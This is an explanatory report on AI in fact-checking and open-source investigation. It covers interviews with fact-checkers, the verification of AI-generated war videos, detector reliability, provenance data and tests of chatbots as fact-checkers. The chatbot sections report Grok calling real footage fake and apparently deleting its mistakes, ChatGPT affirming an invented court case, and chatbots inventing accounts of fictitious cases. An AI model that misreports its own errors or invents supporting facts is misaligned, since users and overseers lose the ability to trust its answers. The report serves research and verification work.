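Replication, though, depends less on an AI tool's inner workings than on whether readers can check its sources. Fact-checkers do not publish a faithful record of their own thinking either. Several found it hard to say how they reach a verdict, and one mentioned instinct. Their research can be chaotic, but the published article leaves out the dead ends and presents the evidence in a logical order. Readers can still test the article because each step refers to a source they can open. Likewise, if an AI tool cites a figure on page 43 of a ministry's report, readers can check that page without knowing how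 the tool produced the citation.

A tool's search log helps fact-checkers see what the tool missed, which they can't learn from a list of good sources. If a tool finds no evidence for a claim about a Polish court case, and its log shows that it searched only in English, the checker knows to search again in Polish. The log has to come from the search software, because a chatbot could invent one.

### Four Nordic organisations

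Organisations with similar professional standards differ in which tasks they give to AI. Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén interviewed 17 people at the four independent fact-checking organisations in the Nordic countries for *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (2024). They spoke to 14 in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and to six in the winter of 2023–24, some of them for the second time.

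| Country | Fact-checkers | Use of generative AI in winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 10 to 15 | writing code, first analysis of data, charts, brainstorming, finding sources |
| Denmark | 10 to 15 | translating long emails, improving language; not allowed for gathering evidence |
| Finland | 3 | experiments with data analysis and occasional searches |
| Sweden | 3 | minimal |

Size partly explains this. A Finnish fact-checker said their organisation lacked the resources to learn and integrate automated tools, while the Norwegian organisation employed people who could program. But the Danish organisation was about as large as the Norwegian one and still barred the use of generative AI to gather evidence, on the grounds that fact-checking relies on human expertise.

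The second round is weak evidence because its six interviews lasted only four to twelve minutes, compared with at least 36 minutes in the first round. That was enough time to record what a person used AI for, but hardly enough to find out why colleagues did something else. Chatbots have also changed a great deal since that winter, so the table is best read as a record of early choices.

### From plans to products

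Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly asked fact-checkers what they would like AI to do. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* draws on interviews from late 2021, in which eight people at Full Fact and a British news organisation, two of them data scientists, were invited to suggest uses for AI.

In *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) studied fact-checkers at an early stage of using the technology. They conducted 30 interviews with 38 people at 29 organisations on six continents. Many of the uses these people envisioned depended on their organisation's work. Editors could use AI for quality control, investigators could use it to analyse trends, and organisations that campaign for better public information could use it to help teach people to judge what they read.

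By 2025, some of the organisations in the study by Bozkurt and colleagues had built their own AI systems and opened chatbots to the public. More people were also asking general-purpose chatbots whether a claim was true, which gave fact-checkers a new competitor. The two samples are too different to measure how much AI use had grown, because Bozkurt and colleagues deliberately chose AI users. IFCN's surveys are better for that. Fact-checkers still seem to insist that humans decide the verdicts, and this has apparently changed much less than their tools.

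All of these studies depend on what people chose to tell a researcher. Interviews are good at uncovering reasons and workarounds. A survey of which tools organisations pay for would probably have missed the Polish fact-checker who avoids paid tools for the sake of her readers. Several interviewees ran the same suspicious image through more than one detection program because they did not trust any single one. An Indian fact-checker said a high score from such a tool made him more confident when he was only half sure. The interview shows that the score influenced him, but not whether the tool was right.

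Interviews cannot measure saved time either. A fact-checker may remember that AI transcribed an hour of speech in two minutes but forget the 20 minutes spent correcting names. None of the interviewers timed the work or compared the results with those of a colleague working without AI.

Researchers who spend time in an office can see some of what people forget to mention. The team that interviewed Full Fact's staff in 2021 had planned to do this, but the pandemic prevented it. *From Fact Checking to Content Moderation Inside a Newsroom* (2026) reports a long-term observational study (an ethnography) of 35 fact-checkers and editors at a major European fact-checking institution. The work began in 2022, and the researchers returned to the office three times over two years. They studied small tasks, such as labelling content and making lists, and relations among colleagues.

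The staff wanted to tell their story, including their fears for the field, but they also wanted to stay loyal to their employer and one another. People in a one-hour interview presumably feel the same conflict and have less time to overcome it. An employee who relies on a chatbot more than the office rules allow has little reason to tell a stranger. Interviews may therefore make fact-checkers' use of AI look more careful than it is.

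### Are fact-checkers protecting their jobs?

Fact-checkers have an interest in believing that only people can do their work. A Norwegian fact-checker told Dierickx and colleagues that he largely opposed automation because it would take away the job he loved. A Finnish one saw little use for generative AI, partly because she thought she was the better writer. A director in Poland told Warren and colleagues that some journalists took pride in not using tools like ChatGPT, and that colleagues feared being accused of using other people's work. Fengler reports that fact-checkers defend their professional authority by insisting that AI is only a tool.

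This caution has a drawback, because claims that nobody has time to check go unanswered, and many organisations have lost staff. Some people who teach fact-checking think AI is already good enough to do much more. Caulfield, who has taught students to check facts for fifteen years, wrote a 3,500-word set of instructions that makes an ordinary chatbot analyse a claim, plan a search and assess the results. He calls it "incredibly solid on text", though less reliable on images. He is judging his own tool, but he knows the work. Many of the sceptical interviewees, by contrast, were describing chatbots from 2023 or 2024.

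The best reply is that an organisation must be accountable when it calls a politician's statement false. It must be able to defend the verdict, show readers the evidence and correct any mistake. It can't do this just by citing a model's output, even if the model is usually right. The Polish director thought that a system which labelled posts true or false without giving reasons would amount to censorship. This argument can be right even if the person making it has a selfish motive.

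Accountability is a strong reason for people to approve verdicts and read the sources behind them, but a much weaker reason to ban AI from looking for evidence, as the Danish organisation did. Fact-checkers already take tips from members of the public they have no reason to trust, because they verify tips before using them. They could treat a chatbot's suggestions the same way.

The remaining objection is the extra work. A Norwegian fact-checker expected a lot of it from going through possible hallucinations and checking every source. If a chatbot suggests 20 sources and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes an hour. That hour is wasted if an ordinary search would have found the only two good ones within 30 minutes, but well spent if one is a court record that nobody would have thought to look for. The Danish rule may have been sensible when most suggestions were bad,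 but the case for it weakens as the suggestions improve.

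## Reports from open-source investigators: checking images that may be generated

Fact-checkers can open a source that a chatbot suggests, but an anonymous video from a war zone usually comes with no source, so investigators have to rely on the footage and what they can learn about the account that posted it. Before 2022, making a convincing fake video took technical skill and special equipment. Now anyone can make one by typing a description. Fiorella said in November 2025 that AI images could pass for photographs at first glance.

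### Checks that generated images weaken

A newly generated clip has no earlier copy, so a reverse image search finds nothing, just as it would for genuine footage filmed an hour ago.

The search is still useful for real photographs that have been altered, since it may turn up the original. In *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, a set of interviews in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Henk van Ess, the trainer who runs ImageWhisperer, calls these hybrids the hardest fakes to spot. His example is an atrocity photograph that is 99 percent real, with only the badge on a soldier's uniform changed. If the forger took the original photograph and never published it, no search will find it.

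Visible flaws are becoming less helpful. Early image generators often drew hands with six fingers, but by late 2025 the clues could be much smaller. Full Fact's *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* lists clues including a camouflage pattern that shifted slightly and a helmet button that changed shape. Compression on social media can blur details that small, so a clip without obvious flaws may still be fake.

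Geolocation can fail because the place doesn't exist or because the investigator is searching the wrong area. If a generator has invented a plausible street, an investigator can compare satellite images all day without finding a match and still not know which is the case. Fiorella said that investigators increasingly reach such dead ends, which take up time they need for genuine material.

If a fake image copies a real street, geolocation succeeds and the fake looks more credible. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, three staff members of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, say they think video generators cannot yet reproduce a real place well enough to pass a careful check, though they expect this to change. Forgers can already edit real pictures instead. As a test, the WITNESS team started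 with a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025. They used AI to restore the building and added a security-camera timestamp of 15 October 2025. An investigator who geolocated the result would find the right building but would need to know about the fire to see that the date was impossible.

Confirming that an event happened does not show that a video of it is real. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated what looked like security-camera footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Some investigators matched the buildings, compared the video with other footage and declared it genuine. Detection specialists whom WITNESS consulted noticed blurring in parts of the frame and thought the blast affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally, so somebody might have altered the video with AI. WITNESS describes the case as unsolved, although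 nobody disputes that the strike happened. A fake video of a real strike can still mislead people about how many died or what the missile hit.

### Checks that still work

Investigators can look for the account that first posted a video that may be generated. The account's other posts may reveal a pattern that one clip does not. If the footage is genuine, it also helps to get the original file from the uploader. Malachy Browne of *The New York Times* told CJR that changes to a copy's frame rate can make an investigator miss an explosion.

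Investigators also look for independent footage of the same event. If a missile hits a busy street, several people may film it from different windows. Faking this is much harder than making one clip, because a forger would need to generate several views that agree on the position of every car and the timing of the blast, then post them from accounts with no visible connection. Investigators still have to confirm that the views are independent, since several accounts may have reposted the same video.

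Satellite images help because they come from someone other than the uploader. If a video shows a collapsed block of flats, a satellite image from the next day should show rubble at that address. The investigator needs to get the image from the satellite company or a trusted archive, since fake satellite images circulate too. In July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth that could produce such fakes, then quickly reversed the decision after journalists and others objected.

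Witnesses can describe what happened before and after a clip and identify which parts of it are wrong. Robert Trafford of Forensic Architecture, a research agency that reconstructs violent events, told CJR that his team now interviews witnesses much more and anchors their accounts in traditional open-source methods. Witnesses make mistakes and some lie, so their accounts need checking as well. Finding witnesses takes time, language skills and trust, and talking to an investigator may put them in danger.

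### A crying soldier, from claim to verdict

In November 2025, as Russian troops closed in on the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, dozens of AI-generated videos appeared to show Ukrainian soldiers surrendering or weeping on their way to the front. The news agency AFP examined more than 70 accounts that shared such videos in German, French, Polish and Slovak. It published the results in *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026) for GADMO, a network of German-language fact-checkers.

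One of the most popular clips showed a young man in a military vehicle saying through tears that he was only 23, had been mobilised and was heading to the front-line town of Chasiv Yar. People shared it as proof that Ukraine was conscripting men that young. AFP and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) both investigated, and DW's *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025) describes most of the steps.

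DW first ran a reverse image search on screenshots from the video. The search found hundreds of copies in a dozen languages, one of them with at least 1.8 million views, but did not show where the video came from.

DW then checked the claim itself. Ukraine had lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024, but never to 23. This refuted the claim about conscription, but it did not show that the video was fake, because a real soldier could lie about his age. The man's helmet also fitted badly and did not match standard Ukrainian equipment, which was suspicious but not conclusive, since soldiers sometimes wear whatever they can get.

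A facial recognition search provided a much better lead, showing that the face belonged to Vladimir Ivanov, a Russian streamer from St Petersburg known as Kussia88. This made it very unlikely that the video showed a Ukrainian conscript, but Ivanov might have acted in it. He responded to the speculation on Telegram without confirming or clearly denying that he was involved.

Both teams then traced the clip to a TikTok account called @fantomoko. The account had posted dozens of similar videos of men in Ukrainian uniform crying in military vehicles, and some carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The face of Aleksei Gubanov, a Russian critic of Vladimir Putin who lives in New York, also appeared repeatedly. Gubanov told DW that someone had used AI to create the videos without his consent.

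Tracing the first uploader settled the case. The watermarks were on other videos, so they are only indirect evidence about this one, but a genuine conscript's plea is unlikely to appear among dozens of AI clips with the same plot. The account had disappeared by the time DW published its article on 10 November, so anyone who started investigating later would have needed copies that others had saved.

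Some of the surrender videos were easier to check. *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk* (Malashenko, 2025) examines three clips from an X post that claimed thousands of soldiers were giving up. A larger preview revealed the Sora watermark on all three, and one soldier wore a Ukrainian flag upside down on his sleeve. The watermark settled these cases, but it is easy to remove. AFP found numerous removal tutorials, especially in Russian, and some uploaders covered the mark with text. A visible watermark isn't perfect proof of AI either, because someone could add one to genuine footage to discredit it.

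Geolocation was little help with these fakes, because a muddy field or the inside of a vehicle offers almost nothing to match. Reuters did use it to check a video of soldiers on motorcycles in fog from the same battle, according to Myth Detector's *Reports and footage claiming that Ukrainian soldiers were captured in Pokrovsk*. Older kinds of deception also continued. Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* describes a post that mixed AI videos with real photographs from an earlier date, so an investigator who checked only for AI would have missed the false date.

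None of this established who ran the campaign. AFP's experts attributed much of the material to pro-Russian actors but had no clear evidence of coordination. One pointed out that some users might just want to earn money from views. Di Salvo argues in *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (2026) that investigators should study the accounts and businesses behind false material as well as individual posts. The Pokrovsk case supports this, since the @fantomoko account gave investigators reason to doubt dozens of videos at once.

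### Tests of AI detectors

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a file came from an image, video or sound generator. Some detectors look for a hidden watermark that the generator adds to its output. Others learn statistical differences between real and generated files.

Detectors made by the companies that build image generators should have the easier job, since each company knows what mark its own generator leaves. In August 2026, after new EU and California transparency rules took effect, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and WITNESS tested such tools. They examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and ran 243 tests. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every image made by its own generator.

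Even a perfect detector for one company's watermark can't rule out that a video was generated. If Google's tool finds no Google watermark, the video may still have come from Sora, or from a free model that adds no watermark.

*The New York Times* tested more than a dozen general detectors and chatbots in over 1,000 scans, and the Oman Observer reprinted the results in *These tools can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* Many tools recognised a simple AI picture of two people laughing. They had more trouble with a picture of an invented seaside port, possibly because some developers train their detectors mainly on faces. Few tools could analyse video, and those that could gave mixed results. Overall, the tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones.

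Most detectors missed alterations to real photographs, including those in a picture of an arrested woman in Minneapolis that the White House had altered and posted. Van Ess worries about these hybrid images. A detector that judges the whole picture may give an altered photograph a low score because nearly all of it is real.

Detectors also tend to perform worse on the files investigators receive than in laboratory tests. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, draws on cases that fact-checkers sent to a network of forensic experts organised by WITNESS. Detectors did well on a fake of a former Ukrainian presidential adviser, who spoke straight to the camera with clear sound. They were useless on a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine, because its quality was too poor. They also failed on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war, because radio speech differed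 from the recordings in their training data. Each time someone forwards a clip through a messaging app, the file may lose more of the detail a detector needs.

Agência Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, studied political fakes that had already gone viral. They found at least 40 AI-generated videos and images between February and June 2026, and detectors frequently failed to recognise them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). The OECD's summary, which was written by AI, gives no failure rate for any tool, so it cannot help an investigator choose a detector.

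### Why one score cannot decide a case

The reliability of a detector's result depends on how common AI fakes are among the files an investigator checks. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of AI videos and wrongly flags 5 percent of real ones. A newsroom uses it on 1,000 videos from regular contributors, of which 20 are AI-generated. The detector flags 18 of the 20, but also 49 of the 980 real ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged videos, or 27 percent, are AI-generated, even though the detector is right about almost 95 percent of the 1,000 videos.

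The table repeats the calculation for collections with more fakes.

| Share of videos that are AI-generated | Chance that a flagged video is AI | Chance that an unflagged video is AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 27 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 20 percent | 82 percent | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 99 percent | 49 percent |

The last row is close to a real collection. Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) reports that Lupa gathered 314 suspicious items from social media and messaging apps in August 2026, during Brazil's election campaign, and found that 282 (90 percent) used AI. In a collection like that, a flag adds little to what the investigator already suspects, and a video that passes the test is about as likely to be fake as real.

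Investigators rarely know a detector's error rates for the kind of file they are checking, which makes the result harder to interpret. A score of 97 percent does not mean there is a 97 percent chance that the video is fake. A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two detectors trained on similar pictures may both fail on the same blurry clip.

### Real footage dismissed as AI

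In March 2026, rumours spread online that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in an Iranian strike and that Israel was covering it up with AI videos. A fake video posted on 11 March fed the rumour. It showed a man resembling Netanyahu on a mound of rubble, and PolitiFact found signs of AI in it, including a worker who vanished.

On 12 March Netanyahu gave a press conference, and people shared a screenshot in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. One post had nearly five million views. BOOM reported that Grok, the chatbot on X, also told users the footage was fake.

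In *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, Tuquero (2026) checked the full recording instead of the screenshot that seemed to show a sixth finger. Netanyahu had five fingers on each hand, and a trick of the light had probably made part of his palm look like another. He had also spoken with reporters by video link, and several news organisations had covered the event. Reporters in the same room would have been better witnesses, but a fake would still have had to respond in real time to those on the link.

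Netanyahu then posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that sceptics shared a detector result that rated this real video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools classified it as real. People who want a particular answer can keep trying detectors until they get it. If 12 detectors each wrongly flag 5 percent of real videos, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will flag a given real video is 46 percent.

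The speculation continued after more videos appeared. A third one showed Netanyahu with the American ambassador, and people compared his ears with older pictures. *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated* (Thompson, 2026) explains that a suit sleeve slides up when a man extends his arm.

Once people know that AI can fake a video, a politician can dismiss genuine but unflattering footage as AI-generated. Researchers call this benefit to liars the "liar's dividend". In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a real video of his own public speech as a deepfake. Experts confirmed that the video was authentic but struggled to present evidence for this, according to anlen and Wojciak. Experts can prove manipulation with a single altered frame, but they can't rule it out however many frames look normal. Testimony from people who attended the speech would probably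 be more convincing than another forensic test.

Imogen Piper, a visual forensics reporter at *The Washington Post*, told CJR that she worries more about proving that something is real than about proving that it is synthetic. An investigator who rejects every doubtful clip will avoid publishing fakes, but may also help someone hide a real crime.

### Labels and signed provenance data

Real footage is easier to authenticate if its history is recorded from the start. Signed provenance data is one such record. A camera or editing program attaches a statement about how it made the file, along with a digital fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later alters the picture without adding a new signed record, the fingerprint no longer matches. The main standard comes from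 the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key signed the record for that exact file, and that nobody has changed the file since. If the investigator trusts the camera maker and the key is secure, this is good evidence that the picture came from a camera, as the record describes. But the scene may be staged, and the caption may be false. A camera pointed at a screen showing an AI video would also produce a correctly signed recording.

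A missing signature is weak evidence that an image is fake. Many cameras don't sign their pictures, a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's record, and platforms often rewrite or remove a file's data during upload, so most genuine war footage that reaches an investigator will have no signature. If newsrooms treated unsigned footage as fake, they would reject material from the people with the oldest phones, who are often closest to the violence.

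Labels that disclose AI content have a similar limitation. Brazil's electoral court requires them on AI political content. Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) reports that VigIA, a Lupa project, analysed 920 pieces of AI content during 40 days of the 2026 campaign. Only 371, about 40 percent, carried a label. VigIA classified 554 of the 920 as deepfakes, meaning imitations of real people.

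A separate Brazilian project reached a similar result. It examined 413 pieces of AI political content from 1 January to 16 August 2026 and found that almost two-thirds had no label (Balduino, 2026, *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório*). About 60 percent of the items were satire, so many people who left out a label may have expected viewers to get the joke. That explanation is less plausible for official campaign accounts, on which Lupa found at least 37 unlabelled AI items in August.

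Both counts leave out unlabelled fakes that fooled the researchers, so the true share without labels is probably higher. A label is good evidence that a post contains AI content, but voters in Brazil's campaign could infer almost nothing from a missing label.

### How VERA Files uses detectors

VERA Files, a fact-checking organisation in the Philippines, has developed a protocol for suspected deepfakes. Celine Samson, who heads its online verification team, presented it at the fact-checkers' annual summit in June 2026 (Nuval, 2026, *GlobalFact 2026*). The protocol gives more weight to traditional verification than to AI detectors. Staff look for visual inconsistencies and go to primary sources, such as an original recording or the person who supposedly appears in the video. They use detectors as additional evidence, and Samson recommends consulting outside specialists such as India's Deepfakes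 Analysis Unit.

Samson has also told her team never to base a fact-check on a single tool, according to VERA Files (2025). In one of the organisation's own cases, a clip and photos of a child and a puppy stranded on a roof during a flood circulated on Facebook. VERA Files ran the clip through the detector Hive Moderation, which gave a 99.5 percent likelihood that it was AI-generated and suggested Sora 2 as the generator. A second detector, WasItAI, gave different results for two screenshots, so if the staff had tested only one with it, the verdict would have depended on which one they picked.

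The fact-checkers concluded from visual red flags and detector results that the clip and photos were AI-generated. They were probably right, but of all the checks in the protocol, these two will lose the most reliability as generators improve. Checking primary sources should stay useful for longer, because a flood affects a particular town on a particular day, and people there would know whether rescuers had found a child on a roof.

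The protocol also suits organisations with little money, since a phone call needs no subscription. Nuval reports that most detectors are trained mainly on data from richer countries and do not work properly with local languages and dialects. A local reporter who knows how a politician normally speaks may notice a mistake that the software misses.

### Whether the old methods still hold

Fiorella and the WITNESS team agree on many of the facts but disagree about how much has changed. Fiorella thinks reverse image search, geolocation and chronolocation still work, though investigations now take longer and need more evidence before publication. The WITNESS team argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind these methods, especially the assumption that footage is more likely to be genuine if an investigator can work out where and when it was filmed.

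WITNESS has the better argument about a single clip. A matching location was strong evidence when few people could put a false event into a real street, but it gets weaker as more people learn how, even if the investigator identifies the street perfectly. Fiorella's argument is better for a full investigation, because he never relied on one match. WITNESS itself advises investigators to document every step, rely on people with local knowledge and compare several independent sources, all of which good investigators did before image generators existed.

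The methods have always been fallible. After an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, news organisations analysed footage of the blast, and some reached contradictory conclusions about who was responsible. They disagreed about how to interpret the videos, not about whether AI had made them.

Fiorella's position depends on investigators having several sources to compare, and these are becoming scarce in some wars. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* told CJR that much less material was available from Iran and Gaza than from Syria or Ukraine. In April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East. An investigator may now have one video, no recent satellite image and no witness who can speak safely. They can't use the video under Fiorella's rule that unverifiable material is not evidence, even if the video is real.

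Extra checks also take time. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, says traditional fact-checking takes hours or days, while a fake can be generated in minutes. Chopra describes an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing that had more than 12 million views before a Community Note appeared, nearly a day after the video was posted. Specialist laboratories can examine only a small fraction of such videos. According to Pesquisa FAPESP (2026), a Brazilian forensic laboratory that works with WITNESS received 20 suspect videos in 2025 and had analysed about 10 in the first months of 2026.

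Piper's answer is to choose carefully which viral AI videos to debunk, because investigators who debunk them all will have no time for anything else. Bellingcat has also changed when it publishes. After the fatal shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti, its founder Eliot Higgins and his colleagues posted findings as they verified them instead of waiting 24 hours for a complete article. Higgins expected false statements from the US government and wanted the evidence to be public first. Publishing early gives journalists verified evidence to ask officials about while people are still paying attention, but it leaves colleagues less time to catch mistakes.

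## Tests of chatbots as sources and as checkers

Many people who doubt a post now ask a chatbot instead of waiting for a fact-checker. Silverman and Mantzarlis's *Briefing* (2026), a newsletter from Indicator, reports that tens of thousands of users a day ask Grok to check a post on X. The organisations that reported to EDMO published 1,361 checks in all of June 2026. This comparison exaggerates the difference because many of Grok's users ask about the same few posts, but Grok still answers far more questions than fact-checkers can.

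Indicator runs a public dashboard of the posts that draw the most English-language requests, and Mantzarlis used its data to show that Grok relies on mainstream sources. Silverman and Mantzarlis also describe a preprint that found Grok's answers during four "misinformation events" in 2025 were more likely to be right as fact-checks accumulated. People who ask before fact-checkers have published anything therefore get the least reliable answers. In March 2026 Grok made false statements about the war with Iran, and X's head of product corrected it. Grok has apparently been deleting its mistakes, so researchers who collect its answers later may undercount its errors.

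### Answers to news questions

The largest test graded by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and graded more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Sourcing was seriously wrong in 31 percent, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major factual errors, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20 percent.

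Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, and this raised the overall rate to 45 percent. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35 percent.

The graders had an interest in the result, since the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce the laws on digital services and media pluralism. But they were also well placed to notice when an assistant credited their own station with something it had never reported. The BBC had published a first round in February 2025, and the assistants had improved somewhat by the second. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the tests on a rolling basis, but no third round seems to have appeared. All four companies have since released newer models, so these figures are out of date. A March 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital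 Journalism at Columbia University is also out of date. Futurism reports that the tools answered more than 60 percent of queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3.

Chatbots did much better in February 2026, when Mirac Suzgun and James Zou tested six of them for Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Every day for two weeks, the researchers produced 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by each of six regional BBC services, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, Grok 4 95.0 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 percent.

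Newer models explain only part of the difference from the broadcasters' result. Suzgun and Zou asked for one fact at a time and offered a choice of answers. When they let the chatbots answer freely, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. The broadcasters counted an answer as faulty if it had even one significant problem. An answer with ten statements, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, has only about a 60 percent chance of being entirely right.

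The chatbots did worst on questions in Hindi, averaging 79.3 percent, compared with 88.9 to 91.3 percent for the other five services. They could read Hindi well enough, but their search tools often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same subject. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10.

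Failures of this kind caused most of the errors. In 38.8 percent of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7 percent it used a related source with different facts. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. Three language models sorted the errors into these categories, so the percentages may not be exact. The choice of the BBC also affected the scores, because the BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its site, which put any company that respected its wishes at a disadvantage. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did.

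A one-day test can miss changes in a chatbot's answers. Full Fact's staff have asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they graded the repeated answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented old rules or figures as current. Several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, so a reader in Scotland might follow advice that applies only in England. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were inconsistent, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

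### Questions built on a falsehood

For *You're right to be skeptical!*, the law librarians McLaren and Rowe (2025) invented a court case and asked several chatbots about it. Some flagged the case as fictitious, but others wrote convincing false accounts of it, occasionally with references to real cases or legislation. A lawyer who looked up only one of the real references would have been falsely reassured.

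McLaren and Rowe used a single invented citation and the chatbots of early 2025, so their experiment shows what the failure looks like but not how often it happens today. Lawyers already knew the danger from *Mata v Avianca*, in which a New York court penalised lawyers in 2023 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT had also confirmed that one of the invented cases was real when one of the lawyers asked.

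Suzgun and Zou tested false premises on a larger scale. Over four days, they altered one detail in each of their questions about American and Canadian news, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88 and 96 percent on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70 percent and GPT-5 only 19 percent. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false details but answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59 percent but scored highest because its searches often turned up the correct facts anyway.

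Chatbots handled well-known propaganda better in August 2026. For Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. According to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026), every chatbot caught the falsehood in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and were less likely than the search engines to pass them on without challenge. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

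A year earlier NewsGuard had reported the opposite trend. Puzhakkal (2025), in *OSINT Pulse*, writes that chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent in August 2024. Over that year the share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31 percent to almost none, as they began to search the live web. The 2026 test used different questions, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the improvement, but the chatbots of 2026 do seem better at judging what they find.

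Chatbots may do better on propaganda than on altered details because a false story that governments promote for weeks attracts published rebuttals, which a chatbot can find, while nobody publishes a rebuttal of a detail that a researcher changed that morning. Grok's improvement as fact-checks accumulate fits this explanation, and so does a study by Matthew DeVerna at Stanford. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that leading models relying on memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale is harsh because it gives equal weight to each category of verdict and treats near misses as errors. The models still performed poorly with reasoning and web search. Access to evidence that people had selected helped more than a smarter model did.

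Answers can also depend on who made the chatbot and where the user is. At the GlobalFact summit in June 2026, Hyrije Mehmeti of the Kosovan organisation Hibrid.info presented a test that gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate and consistent, with occasional errors. Alice refused to answer more often, switched to Russian and departed from the facts along ideological lines, especially on sensitive topics. Jacobson gives neither the number of prompts nor the chatbots' versions, so the ranking is hard to assess. The finding about location matters more for fact-checkers, because if the same prompt produces a different answer in another country, a published check that relies on a chatbot's answer fails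 IFCN's rule that readers must be able to repeat the check.

Accuracy scores also miss some harms. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but made conspiracy theories look more respectable because they failed on context and judgement.

### Photographs

In the summer of 2025 the Tow Center showed seven chatbots ten pictures by agency photojournalists and asked whether each was real, who took it, where and when. A fact-checker could answer these questions fairly quickly with a reverse image search. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers had the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model, got all three right just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot received 40 of the 280 queries, GPT-5 gave ten or eleven of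 the 14 correct answers, and the other six gave three or four between them.

These failures occurred because most of the chatbots described the picture in words and then searched for those words, which could fit many pictures. A reverse image search compares the picture itself with stored pictures. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine because both had partly collapsed ceilings. Grok identified a photograph of the 2024 Valencia floods as Venice because someone in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

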